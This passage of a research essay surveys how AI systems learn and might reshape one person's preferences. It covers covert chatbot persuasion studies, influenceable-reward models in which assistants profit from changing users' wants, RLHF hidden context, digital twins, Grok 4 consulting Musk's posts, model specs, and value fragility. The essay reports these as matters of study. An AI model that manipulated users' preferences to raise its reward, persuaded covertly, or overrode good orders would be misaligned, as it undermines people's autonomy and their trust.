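The effect was small partly because the chatbot seldom had an opening to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. But even among people who did receive the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, because a passing remark is much weaker than a whole conversation. Timing may also matter, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. The effect was somewhat larger, at about 0.10, among people whose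 conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, but this comparison is less reliable because those people weren't a random group.

People who used the covert chatbot were also more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about a company that quietly edits a chatbot's instructions to promote a policy, but less so about an AI that serves one person for years. Basic income seldom comes up in conversation, but an assistant that helps someone eat better has a chance to influence them at every meal. Velez and colleagues also told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade, whereas an AI that optimised a person's satisfaction could try many approaches and keep whichever worked.

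### Changed opinions and changed values

Neither experiment shows that the AI changed anyone's values. Suppose a woman supports basic income because she wants less poverty, and a chatbot convinces her that basic income would make poverty worse. She now opposes the policy, but she still wants less poverty. If the chatbot had instead made her care less about poverty, we would expect her views on food banks and school meals to change too, and we would expect her to keep opposing basic income even after learning that the chatbot's claims were wrong.

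The link between persuasion and the number of factual claims suggests that many participants changed their beliefs, although Hackenburg and colleagues can't rule out that people took a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. An AI that learns a reward function from the woman's choices could easily miss this distinction, because it would record in both cases that she has stopped wanting basic income. If her new belief is false, the AI would pursue a policy she would reject if she knew the facts.

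There is better evidence that people's own actions can change their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research since the 1950s in which people value an option more after choosing it and value the one they rejected less. This happens mostly when their initial preference is weak or uncertain. An AI that decided which choices to offer someone, and in what order, could therefore influence their preferences without arguing for anything.

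### How an AI could benefit from changing the person

An AI that maximises how well a person's preferences are satisfied can raise its score by changing those preferences as well as by changing the world to meet them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it goes on to support her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up content, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

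The assistant's goal is to give Alice whatever she wants, and that goal stays the same when her wants change. In the same way, a man whose goal is to wear the latest fashion keeps that goal when the fashion changes. If he could also decide what was fashionable, he might choose whatever was easiest to buy. People often argue that an intelligent agent will protect its goals, since someone who doesn't want to kill would refuse a pill that made them want to. This doesn't protect Alice, because the assistant can keep its goal while changing what she wants.

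Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a version of the Markov decision process, the model of states, actions and rewards used in inverse reinforcement learning. They add a "cognitive state" θ, which includes anything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions affect both the world and θ:

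T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.

Each reward function can evaluate any action, including one the AI takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. This lets the model represent people's views about what should happen to them after they change. An AI influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing.

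The simplest example has two cognitive states. Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories and doesn't want to see them. Each day, the AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist the next day, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob evaluate these actions as follows:

| Who evaluates the action | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
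|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI plans for ten days and adds up each day's reward as Bob evaluates it that day. Doing nothing gives 10 a day, for a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every day gives −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

Even if the influenced Bob valued each day of conspiracy theories at only 11, the AI would still influence him given enough time. Over ten days, influencing him would total −100 + 9 × 11 = −1, so the AI would leave him alone. Over 112 days, it would total −100 + 111 × 11 = 1,121, compared with 1,120 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, with two reward functions and a permanent change, influencing the person yields a higher total reward over a long enough period if the change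 raises the average reward the AI can obtain afterwards.

### Eight possible objectives

The paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's reward functions should count. Two further examples help show how the rules fail. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. In the other, a website's user enjoys clickbait at first and then loses trust in the site.

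| Objective | Which evaluations count | What happens to natural Bob over ten days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI influences him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI influences him | Ignores what earlier selves wanted |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI leaves him alone | Can prevent later changes of mind, and pushes Derek into poetry |
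| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on their natural development, and also pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI leaves him alone | Rules out good influence, such as teaching |
| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring the future | The AI leaves him alone | Serves clickbait and can't pursue long-term benefits |
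| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen cognitive state | Depends on the chosen state | Someone has to choose the state |
| ParetoUD | All of them: none may rate the result below doing nothing | The AI leaves him alone | Often allows the AI to do nothing else |

Final reward encourages influence even more strongly than real-time reward. Even if the AI planned only one day ahead, it would show Bob the conspiracy theories, because he would afterwards rate that day at 100 instead of 10.

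Fixing the target at the start, as Armstrong's procedure does, protects natural Bob but doesn't always remove the incentive to influence people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will change him back if he stops believing the theories. Satisfying Derek's initial preference requires changing him into someone who dislikes the result. An AI can therefore have a reason to influence a person even if it gains nothing from how they evaluate its actions later.

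Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help. An AI that plans only a short way ahead has less time to influence people and less to gain from it, but it also overlooks delayed harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, selects a policy that every version of the person considers at least as good as inaction, and that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. It allows influence that every version welcomes. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies, because natural Bob objects to any exposure.

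A better formula would not solve the problem, because the same numbers can also describe a case in which influence seems good. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is active, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired. If tired Diana's evaluations match natural Bob's, and active Diana's match influenced Bob's, the two problems are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only these numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, so they must be relying on something that isn't in the model.

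Designers must still decide how each version of Bob counts if they make θ part of the outcome and use a single reward function, as one might split Maurice's "home" into home with and without cowardice. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can rewrite any objective they have chosen as a fixed reward function by including the person's whole history in the state, but they have to choose the objective first. If the function simply uses Bob's evaluation at each moment, it is the same as real-time reward.

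Some of the model's assumptions are debatable. Real-time reward adds natural Bob's numbers to influenced Bob's as if they were on the same scale. Pettigrew's average has the same problem. If the two Bobs knew that the AI would add up their answers, each could exaggerate to get his way. The model also treats the reward functions and how they change as known, but a real AI would have to learn them.

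### Values without the AI's influence

Three of the objectives compare the AI's plan with what would happen if the AI did nothing. For a film recommender, researchers could estimate this by studying people who don't use it. That would be much harder for a superintelligent AI that affects work, education and politics, because no comparable group would be unaffected. Chess programs, which are far simpler, have already changed how people play chess and think about it.

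Designers might instead use what the person wanted before the AI existed. But those preferences would offer little guidance on technologies that came later, such as ways of redesigning one's own mind. Averaging a person's values over several years would only slow down an AI trying to change them.

Another option is to forbid methods that damage people, such as terrifying them or getting them addicted. That would rule out some of the worst influence, but parents, teachers and religions can change people's values considerably without doing obvious damage, and an AI could use the same methods. The designers would still have to specify which changes the AI should encourage, or it might encourage whichever made people easiest to please.

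### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran think that influence is unavoidable, so designers should govern it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and model how these develop alongside a person's beliefs. The AI estimates the person's well-being over time and tries to increase it within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** limit conflict between the person's wants, goals, identity and values.
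- **Reflective endorsement:** avoid outcomes that the person will reject when looking back.
- **Bounded influence:** limit how much and how fast the AI changes the person's preferences.
- **Epistemic integrity:** don't make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** keep their options open when it is unclear what they want.

Kanwal and Tran call these meta-preferences, but the designers impose them, whatever the person thinks of them. Bounded influence has the most definite formula. If π is the AI's policy, π₀ is a baseline policy and d measures the distance between expected preferences, then:

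Σ d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B, with the sum taken over all times t, and no single term greater than δ_max.

B is the total influence allowed, and δ_max is the most allowed at any one time. Suppose Diana's preference for exercise is 0 when she is tired and 1 when she is active. If the baseline is an AI that does nothing, ten days of nudging make her preference differ from the baseline by 1 on nine of the days, for a total of 9. If B is 3, this nudging is not allowed. If the baseline is a human trainer who would have nudged her just as often, the total is 0 and the nudging is allowed. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline varies, and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education.

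The constraints improve on a rule that uses only the rewards. Reflective endorsement counts against making Derek a poet, since he would regret it. It would allow influencing Bob, who ends up pleased, but epistemic integrity counts against that because conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate. Encouraging Diana to exercise need not make hers less accurate, so epistemic integrity separates her case from Bob's, even though the two are identical in Carroll and colleagues' model.

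Alice's case is harder because her wish for fast food conflicts with her commitment to health, and the AI could reduce the conflict by weakening either one. Kanwal and Tran want practical goals to support deeper commitments, but their formula for coherence measures only how much the layers conflict. The AI could therefore satisfy the formula by soothing her worries about her health, as long as it told her nothing false and stayed within the limit on influence.

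Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and have not tested it. They leave open how to separate the layers, how to measure distance and factual error, and what the limits should be. The AI would also have to infer preferences and beliefs from behaviour, so it would again face the problem of telling them apart. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because the person may need help to change.

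The constraints are least helpful when someone could be content with either of two lives. An AI could persuade the childless woman to have a child without saying anything false, and she might well be glad afterwards. Whether the constraints allowed this would depend largely on the baseline and on B, and Kanwal and Tran don't propose a value for either.

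## What AI systems trained on or imitating people's preferences show

Kanwal and Tran have not tested their framework, but developers have trained chatbots on people's preferences for years. Researchers have also built simulations designed to answer questions as a particular person would. Both kinds of system show how much of one person's preferences current methods capture.

### From comparisons to a reward model

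Many chatbots owe part of their behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

1. People known as annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a separate neural network, the reward model, to give every answer a score. They adjust it until the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible, usually on the assumption that annotators are Boltzmann-rational.
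3. They train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

The reward model receives the request and the answer but not the circumstances in which a person judged the answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything else that affected the judgement "hidden context", such as the annotator's identity, their instructions, a bias or the day of the week. In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, using feedback from its customers. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students miss information they badly need.

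Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers, regardless of how strongly people prefer the winner.

The theorem also applies to one person whose preferences depend on context. Suppose the manager who values candour at work and loyalty at home trains an AI to draft feedback. She is thinking of a colleague in 60% of the comparisons and of her brother in the other 40%, but the data don't record which.

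| Draft | Value to her at work | Value to her at home | Average value | Comparisons won with two drafts | Comparisons won with three drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle but honest | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 40% | 70% |
| Praise only | 0 | 6 | 2.4 | – | 20% |

If the manager compares only the first two drafts, the reward model ranks the frank one higher because she chooses it more often. That ranking doesn't reflect that frankness matters a little to her at work and gentleness matters a great deal at home. Adding the third draft reverses the order of the first two, because she prefers the gentle draft to the third in both settings. The reversal comes entirely from combining the two settings. It isn't a decoy effect, although it looks like one, because her ranking in each setting stays the same.

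If she could report the values themselves, a standard regression would recover the averages in the table and favour the gentle draft. But she would have to use the same scale at work and at home, and the AI would still write the same feedback for her colleagues and her brother.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training reward models to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded affects the judgement. They tried this on data in which some annotators had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless, and the method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each annotator had used. The AI could similarly use it to detect that the manager's view of frankness varies, but not to find out who was going to read the feedback.

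### Giving the reward model the context

The obvious remedy is to record the context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that annotators agree on the better of two answers only about 65% of the time, partly because the request leaves so much open. The best answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They propose that an AI first identify the context and then judge the answers within it. They prove a limit on the resulting error:

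error in the preference ≤ error when the AI has the true context + difference made by assuming the wrong context

The gentle draft is worth 10 more than the frank one for the manager's brother, but 1 less for a colleague. An AI that knows these values but mistakes her brother for a colleague would therefore misjudge the difference between the drafts by 11, entirely because it got the context wrong.

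The difficulty is deciding how much to include in the context. A vague description leaves most of the judgement to be made. If the context instead states which answer the person prefers, judging is trivial, but finding the context is as hard as the original problem. Splitting Herb's shares according to the alternative on offer made his preferences consistent in the same trivial way. Pitis and colleagues expect a smooth trade-off between these extremes. In their experiments, specific criteria helped most, followed by descriptions of a scenario and then a general profile of the user.

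To test whether reward models use context, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and which of two essays is better depends on whether the criterion is verified facts about nutrition and history or the economic effects on the food industry. The models of the time did better with the added context but sometimes failed to take full account of it. After training on such examples, a small model outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and a model ten times its size.

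Those models are now old, and the researchers deliberately made the examples easy to judge once the context was known. A more lasting result may be that 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of a user. A profile works well for someone who applies the same standards everywhere. The manager's profile would also have to include where each of her standards applies, and 32 choices made at the office would provide no information about how she treats her family.

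### Simulating particular people

Some researchers model one person at a time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a "digital twin" as a model that is built from one person's real responses and has to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers usually put the person's earlier answers into a language model's prompt and ask it to imitate that person.

The best-known attempt is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played economic games for real money. They repeated the survey and the games two weeks later so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's responses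 were.

In the original results, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), simulations based on the interviews were 85% as accurate at predicting survey answers as the participants' own earlier answers were. Simulations based only on demographic facts such as age and race reached about 70%. Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 and adding survey answers to some of the simulations. They removed the questions they wanted to predict, along with any that overlapped with them. The revised results are as follows:

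| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched exactly | Average error in the games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 0.39 |
| Typical response (most common answer, or average choice in the games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

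The best simulation scored 72.8%, which is about 92% of the participants' own consistency. Giving everybody the most common answer would score 75% of that consistency, so the 92% makes simulations look more personal than they are. The interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure.

Some of this success came from finding facts in the transcript. Participants gave the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and the answers to about four in ten could be inferred from what they said. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

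In the games, however, where participants had to decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger, the simulations with more personal information were no more accurate than those with demographic facts alone. None was clearly more accurate than predicting the average choice. They tended to choose whatever earned the most money, which real people often didn't. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and the values they express, but may not capture how these translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. An AI that built a utility function from interviews alone could therefore learn a person's stated preferences much better than their revealed ones.

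### New kinds of question

The survey questions resembled the material in the interviews, and a superintelligent AI would face decisions that resemble nothing in its data. Studies with the *Twin-2K-500* (2025) dataset give some idea of what happens when the questions change. The dataset contains answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. On questions held back from the twins, the twins' accuracy was about 72%, compared with 82% for people answering the same questions again. (Here a near miss earns partial credit, so these figures aren't comparable with the survey scores above.)

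Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The twins' raw accuracy was 74.8%, no lower than before, though the questions differed, so the two scores can't be compared directly. The hundreds of answers about each person added almost nothing to accuracy, since simulations given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6% and simulations given no information about the person scored 73.4%. Random answers scored 62.9%.

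The additional personal information did help the twins tell people apart. For each question, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.08 for twins given no personal information. They explain that the correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. The demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while the full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins put the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

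A utility function has to capture what one person wants and by how much, so absolute error matters as well as whether the model ranks people in the right order. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that when a model predicts personality from what people write, a low average error can simply mean that its predictions stay close to how most people score.

Success on new examples of a familiar task is easier to find. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that transferred to 30 new people and 20 new products within a pricing task. The paper does not claim the system would work for other kinds of question.

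The twins in the 19 studies also reproduced human biases unreliably. They showed no decoy effect, and they showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with the preselected option) in a well-known experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training data included descriptions of the well-known experiment. This makes it harder to use a twin to separate a person's values from their errors, since the twin's errors may come from the training data and not from the person.

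Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, and newer models with richer data do better on some of these tests. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, simulations given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation more often than with the person they represented (75% against 61%). Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the person more often than with the generic simulation (73% against 64%). So simulations don't have to lack individuality, at least for opinions close to those the person has already given.

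### What a profile makes too predictable

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) studied how a language model produces such answers. They built 14,000 simulated people from individual participants in the European Social Survey across 28 countries, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the real participants' answers. They used two fairly small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

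The simulations' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they represented, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with the same profile. Real people's own answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the simulations were closer to the typical answer than the people they represented were.

Personal values had too much influence on the models' answers, accounting for more than half of the predictable variation in one model and about 70% in the other, compared with roughly a third in real people. If a profile rates tradition highly, the model tends to give the traditional answer to any question that seems related, whereas real people who value tradition often don't. This fits the earlier finding that people can keep the same ranking of values and still reach different verdicts on particular cases. An AI that inferred someone's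 wishes from their values in this way would attribute more consistent opinions to them than they actually have.

Asking the model the same question again didn't restore the missing variety. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among real people that the profile doesn't explain. A person may depart from the typical answer because of their history or their reasons, and random variation in a model's output can't supply those.

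People's preferences also change, and *AI YOU Town* (2026) argues that simulating a real individual means modelling how they do. It describes a loop in which the simulation's interactions are used as new evidence to update the person's profile. But those interactions are evidence about the profile that produced them, so an error in the profile could reinforce itself unless the real person corrects it. For example, a simulation that wrongly prefers quiet evenings could decline every simulated party, making the person look even more solitary in the updated profile.

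### A chatbot that looked up one person's opinions

None of these systems was acting for the person it modelled. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched the social network X for Musk's posts about a controversial question before giving its own view. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher who documented the behaviour, thought there was a good chance it was unintended.

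xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, concerned questions such as "What do you think?" According to the company, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the chatbot's instructions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the new instructions told Grok not to base its preferences on its developers' public statements. They called the earlier behaviour wrong for a "truth-seeking AI" and said that a fix to the underlying model was on the way.

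The episode shows that an AI can come to treat one person's opinions as a guide without being explicitly told to. If Grok had been running a company instead of answering questions, xAI might have found the problem harder to notice and reverse. The episode doesn't test the proposal to maximise one person's utility function, because Grok wasn't acting to bring about whatever Musk would rank highest. Posts on X are also a narrow kind of stated preference, since people write them for an audience, usually about the news of the day, and seldom reveal how they would trade one goal against another.

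### What developers say they are aiming for

Leading developers do not describe their goal as maximising anyone's utility function. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, and that they must also remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

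OpenAI's updated Model Spec names five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A new part of the Spec covers how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person wants.

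The Spec also addresses idealised preferences, warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user asks the AI to send an angry email, the AI may point out that they could regret it and help them think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An AI that followed an ideal adviser, a wiser version of the user, would have less reason to wait for the user to decide, because it would count the adviser's verdict as what the user wants.

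This approach doesn't require the AI to have an answer for every possible case. If the manager hasn't decided how to weigh candour against loyalty, the AI can ask her when the choice comes up. But it still has to judge when to ask and what to mention, and mentioning different considerations could lead her to a different choice. The five values can also conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

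Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Other developers have published similar documents. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes in detail the values and behaviour it wants its model to have, and warns that the model might not always live up to them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's document focuses more on character and OpenAI's more on principles and rules. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) find that developers around the world have begun to publish such specifications, and list eight open problems in writing them.

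### From present systems to a superintelligent one

Some weaknesses of today's simulations will probably shrink. Better data and newer models have already made survey predictions more specific to each person, and a superintelligent AI could observe someone for years instead of reading a two-hour interview. A correlation of 0.20 today is therefore not a limit on what such an AI could learn.

The result about hidden context is different because it already assumes unlimited data. Greater intelligence would not change the ranking that the manager's unlabelled comparisons produce. A more capable AI might notice from the wording of a request that she is writing to her brother, but then the context would no longer be hidden. It could not recover context that left no trace in anything it observed.

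Even a perfect simulation would not solve Christiano's problem of telling a person's values from their mistakes. The tests also compare simulations with answers people have given, so they can't show whether a simulation is right about a situation nobody has faced.

Finally, researchers score simulations by their average error over questions chosen in advance, whereas an AI that maximised a utility function would choose the outcomes itself. Suppose a simulation of a person rates 1,000 plans for that person's future. It rates 999 exactly as the person would after living through them, but gives the highest rating to the one plan the person would find unbearable. A test that counted correct ratings would give the simulation 99.9%, but an AI that carried out the highest-rated plan would choose the unbearable one.

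## Arguments about optimising one person's values in unfamiliar situations

In the example of the 1,000 plans, one wrong rating led the AI to an unbearable future. People who believe in value fragility expect this to usually happen when an AI optimises a target that is almost right. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes their view that the future would probably be worthless or horrible, not just different from what the person wanted.

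The claim that people who start with slightly different values would still disagree after careful reflection is separate from the claim that values are fragile. Two sisters might eventually reach exactly the same values, but an AI with a slightly different target could still create a future that both found worthless. Or the sisters might never agree, yet each might be happy in the future the other would choose.

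### How two targets come apart

The usual argument for fragility is that a wrong utility function may match the true one only among familiar options, and a strong optimiser searches far beyond them. The highest-scoring option could then be no better, by the person's standards, than a random one, and a random arrangement of matter contains very little that anyone values. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

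Suppose a man has ten free hours a week and spends x of them exercising and y with friends. The value of his week is ln x + ln y, so doubling the hours of either activity always adds the same amount. His AI's designers noticed that he did little exercise and felt better when he did more, so they gave the AI a target that counts only x.

| Hours of exercise (the AI's target) | Hours with friends | True value to him |
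|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The target and the true value rank every option the same way up to five hours of exercise. An AI that could adjust his week by only an hour or two would help him, and its success would suggest that the target was correct. An AI with full control of his time would keep increasing his exercise, and the true value would fall without limit as he approached ten hours.

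How much harm an error does depends on the kind of error. If the target were 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y, the weights would be wrong, but the AI would choose six hours of exercise, for a true value of 3.18, which is almost as good as the best possible week. The target x + 0.9y would also give both activities roughly the right importance, but it would leave out diminishing returns, so the AI would eliminate the man's time with friends.

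*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies this second kind of case. It finds conditions under which optimising a target can be catastrophic even though the target includes all the attributes people care about. It also describes a target whose highest-scoring state is the worst one for humans. With weak optimisation, the probabilities of different outcomes fluctuate, so early results can be a poor guide to the final outcome.

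Carlsmith accepts that the general argument is not conclusive, because its defenders need to say more about when and why the match fails. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples of fragility are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. Yudkowsky imagines futures without boredom, without contact with reality or without consciousness.

### Targets with something missing

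The clearest formal results concern targets that leave something out. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves that the pattern in the man's week is quite general. (He had published a version of these theorems with Simon Zhuang in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).) His model describes the world by a list of attributes and makes four assumptions:

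- The person always prefers more of any attribute, other things being equal.
- The attributes compete for shared resources, so only some combinations are possible.
- Each attribute has a lower bound, set by forces outside the AI's control.
- The AI's target increases with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound, but this need not be a disaster. If the man were guaranteed an hour a week with his friends, the AI would stop at nine hours of exercise, and he would be exactly as well off as he was with one hour of exercise.

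The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete target eventually brings the person down to any given level of utility, however low. First, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good for the person must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than that level. Second, the lower bound on an omitted attribute must be low enough.

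Diminishing returns can satisfy this requirement. Hadfield-Menell proves that it holds if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, if the utility gained per unit of resources falls towards zero as an attribute grows, and if each further unit of improvement in an attribute always takes more than a negligible amount of resources. The first condition is restrictive, but diminishing returns are common. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, and it allows for early benefits like those from the man's first few extra hours of exercise.

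More data may not reveal that an AI's model of a person's values leaves out something relevant. Hadfield-Menell simulated a robot that inferred what a person wanted from their imperfect orders and overrode orders that conflicted with its inference. If the robot's model included irrelevant features, it learned slowly but performed well after 100 orders. If the model lacked relevant features, the robot kept overriding good orders, and the person could be worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. Hadfield-Menell suggests giving the robot a more complex model when in doubt.

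He also considers two remedies. The first is to forbid the AI from changing anything the target omits. The man's AI then could not take time from his friends, but it could do his shopping, which would free two more hours and let him exercise for three. His week would be worth ln 3 + ln 9 = 3.30. This works in theory, but designers would have to protect attributes they had not thought of.

The second remedy is to keep updating the target. At each point, it should include the attributes that give the person the most extra utility for the resources they use. For the man, this means exercise until he reaches five hours, when more exercise would help him less than time with friends. Hadfield-Menell proves that small steps chosen this way help the person, as long as the AI doesn't waste the resources it takes from other attributes. But somebody has to notice when the target needs to change, and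 the AI has to let them change it. This protection is lost if a utility function is built once and then maximised.

A target can also include too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that giving a means even a little value of its own can have severe effects. Suppose a woman saves up to travel. Each trip is worth 100 to her and takes about 100 days to save for, so travel gives her about 1 a day. Her AI's target also gives 5 for every day she has the fare in the bank. The AI would never let her spend the money, because keeping it scores more per day than travel does, even though she gets nothing from it. An observer who saw her saving month after month could easily conclude that she valued the money for its own sake.

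### From machines to other people

Carlsmith applies the argument for fragility to people, since it doesn't depend on the optimiser being a machine with strange values. Some of his friends would accept a life inside a machine that supplied perfect experiences, or would be content to repeat the best possible experience forever. If Yudkowsky is right about what makes the future worthwhile, futures designed by these friends would be worthless to him.

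People with different moral views often agree in ordinary life. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region. A utilitarian and a religious believer may both give to charity, but the utilitarian's ideal universe might be full of drugged, blissful rats, while the believer's might be full of people singing hymns. Utilitarians can also disagree with each other, since one who wants to maximise happiness would fill the universe with it, while one who only wants to prevent suffering might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

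Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and those close to them, so an AI that serves one person might be optimising a utility function that gives hardly any weight to everyone else.

Carlsmith then applies the argument to a single life. Someone who reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion may never have exactly the same values again. If every small difference is disastrous under extreme optimisation, people can trust only their present selves with the future, not even their later selves. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because it puts faith in nobody else. He presents it as where the premises lead unless something stops them, but he doesn't hold this view himself or attribute it to Yudkowsky.

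If an AI optimises for a person's values as they were at one moment, the person's later opinion of the result depends on how their later values differ from those. The nurse's weights on contemplation and service were 0.375 and 0.625 after one order of experiences, and the reverse after the other. Suppose an AI divides ten units of resources according to the first set of weights, and her weights later change to the second set.

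If value grows in proportion to resources, the AI spends everything on service, which by her later standards is as bad as losing 40% of the resources. If value grows with the logarithm of resources, the AI gives 6.25 units to service and 3.75 to contemplation, which is only as bad as losing 12%. Neither result is close to worthless, because each version of her cares about both things. But if the first version had not cared about contemplation at all, the AI would have given it nothing, and with logarithmic value the loss to her later self would be unlimited. A change in the weights of her values may therefore be tolerable even when losing one of them entirely is not.

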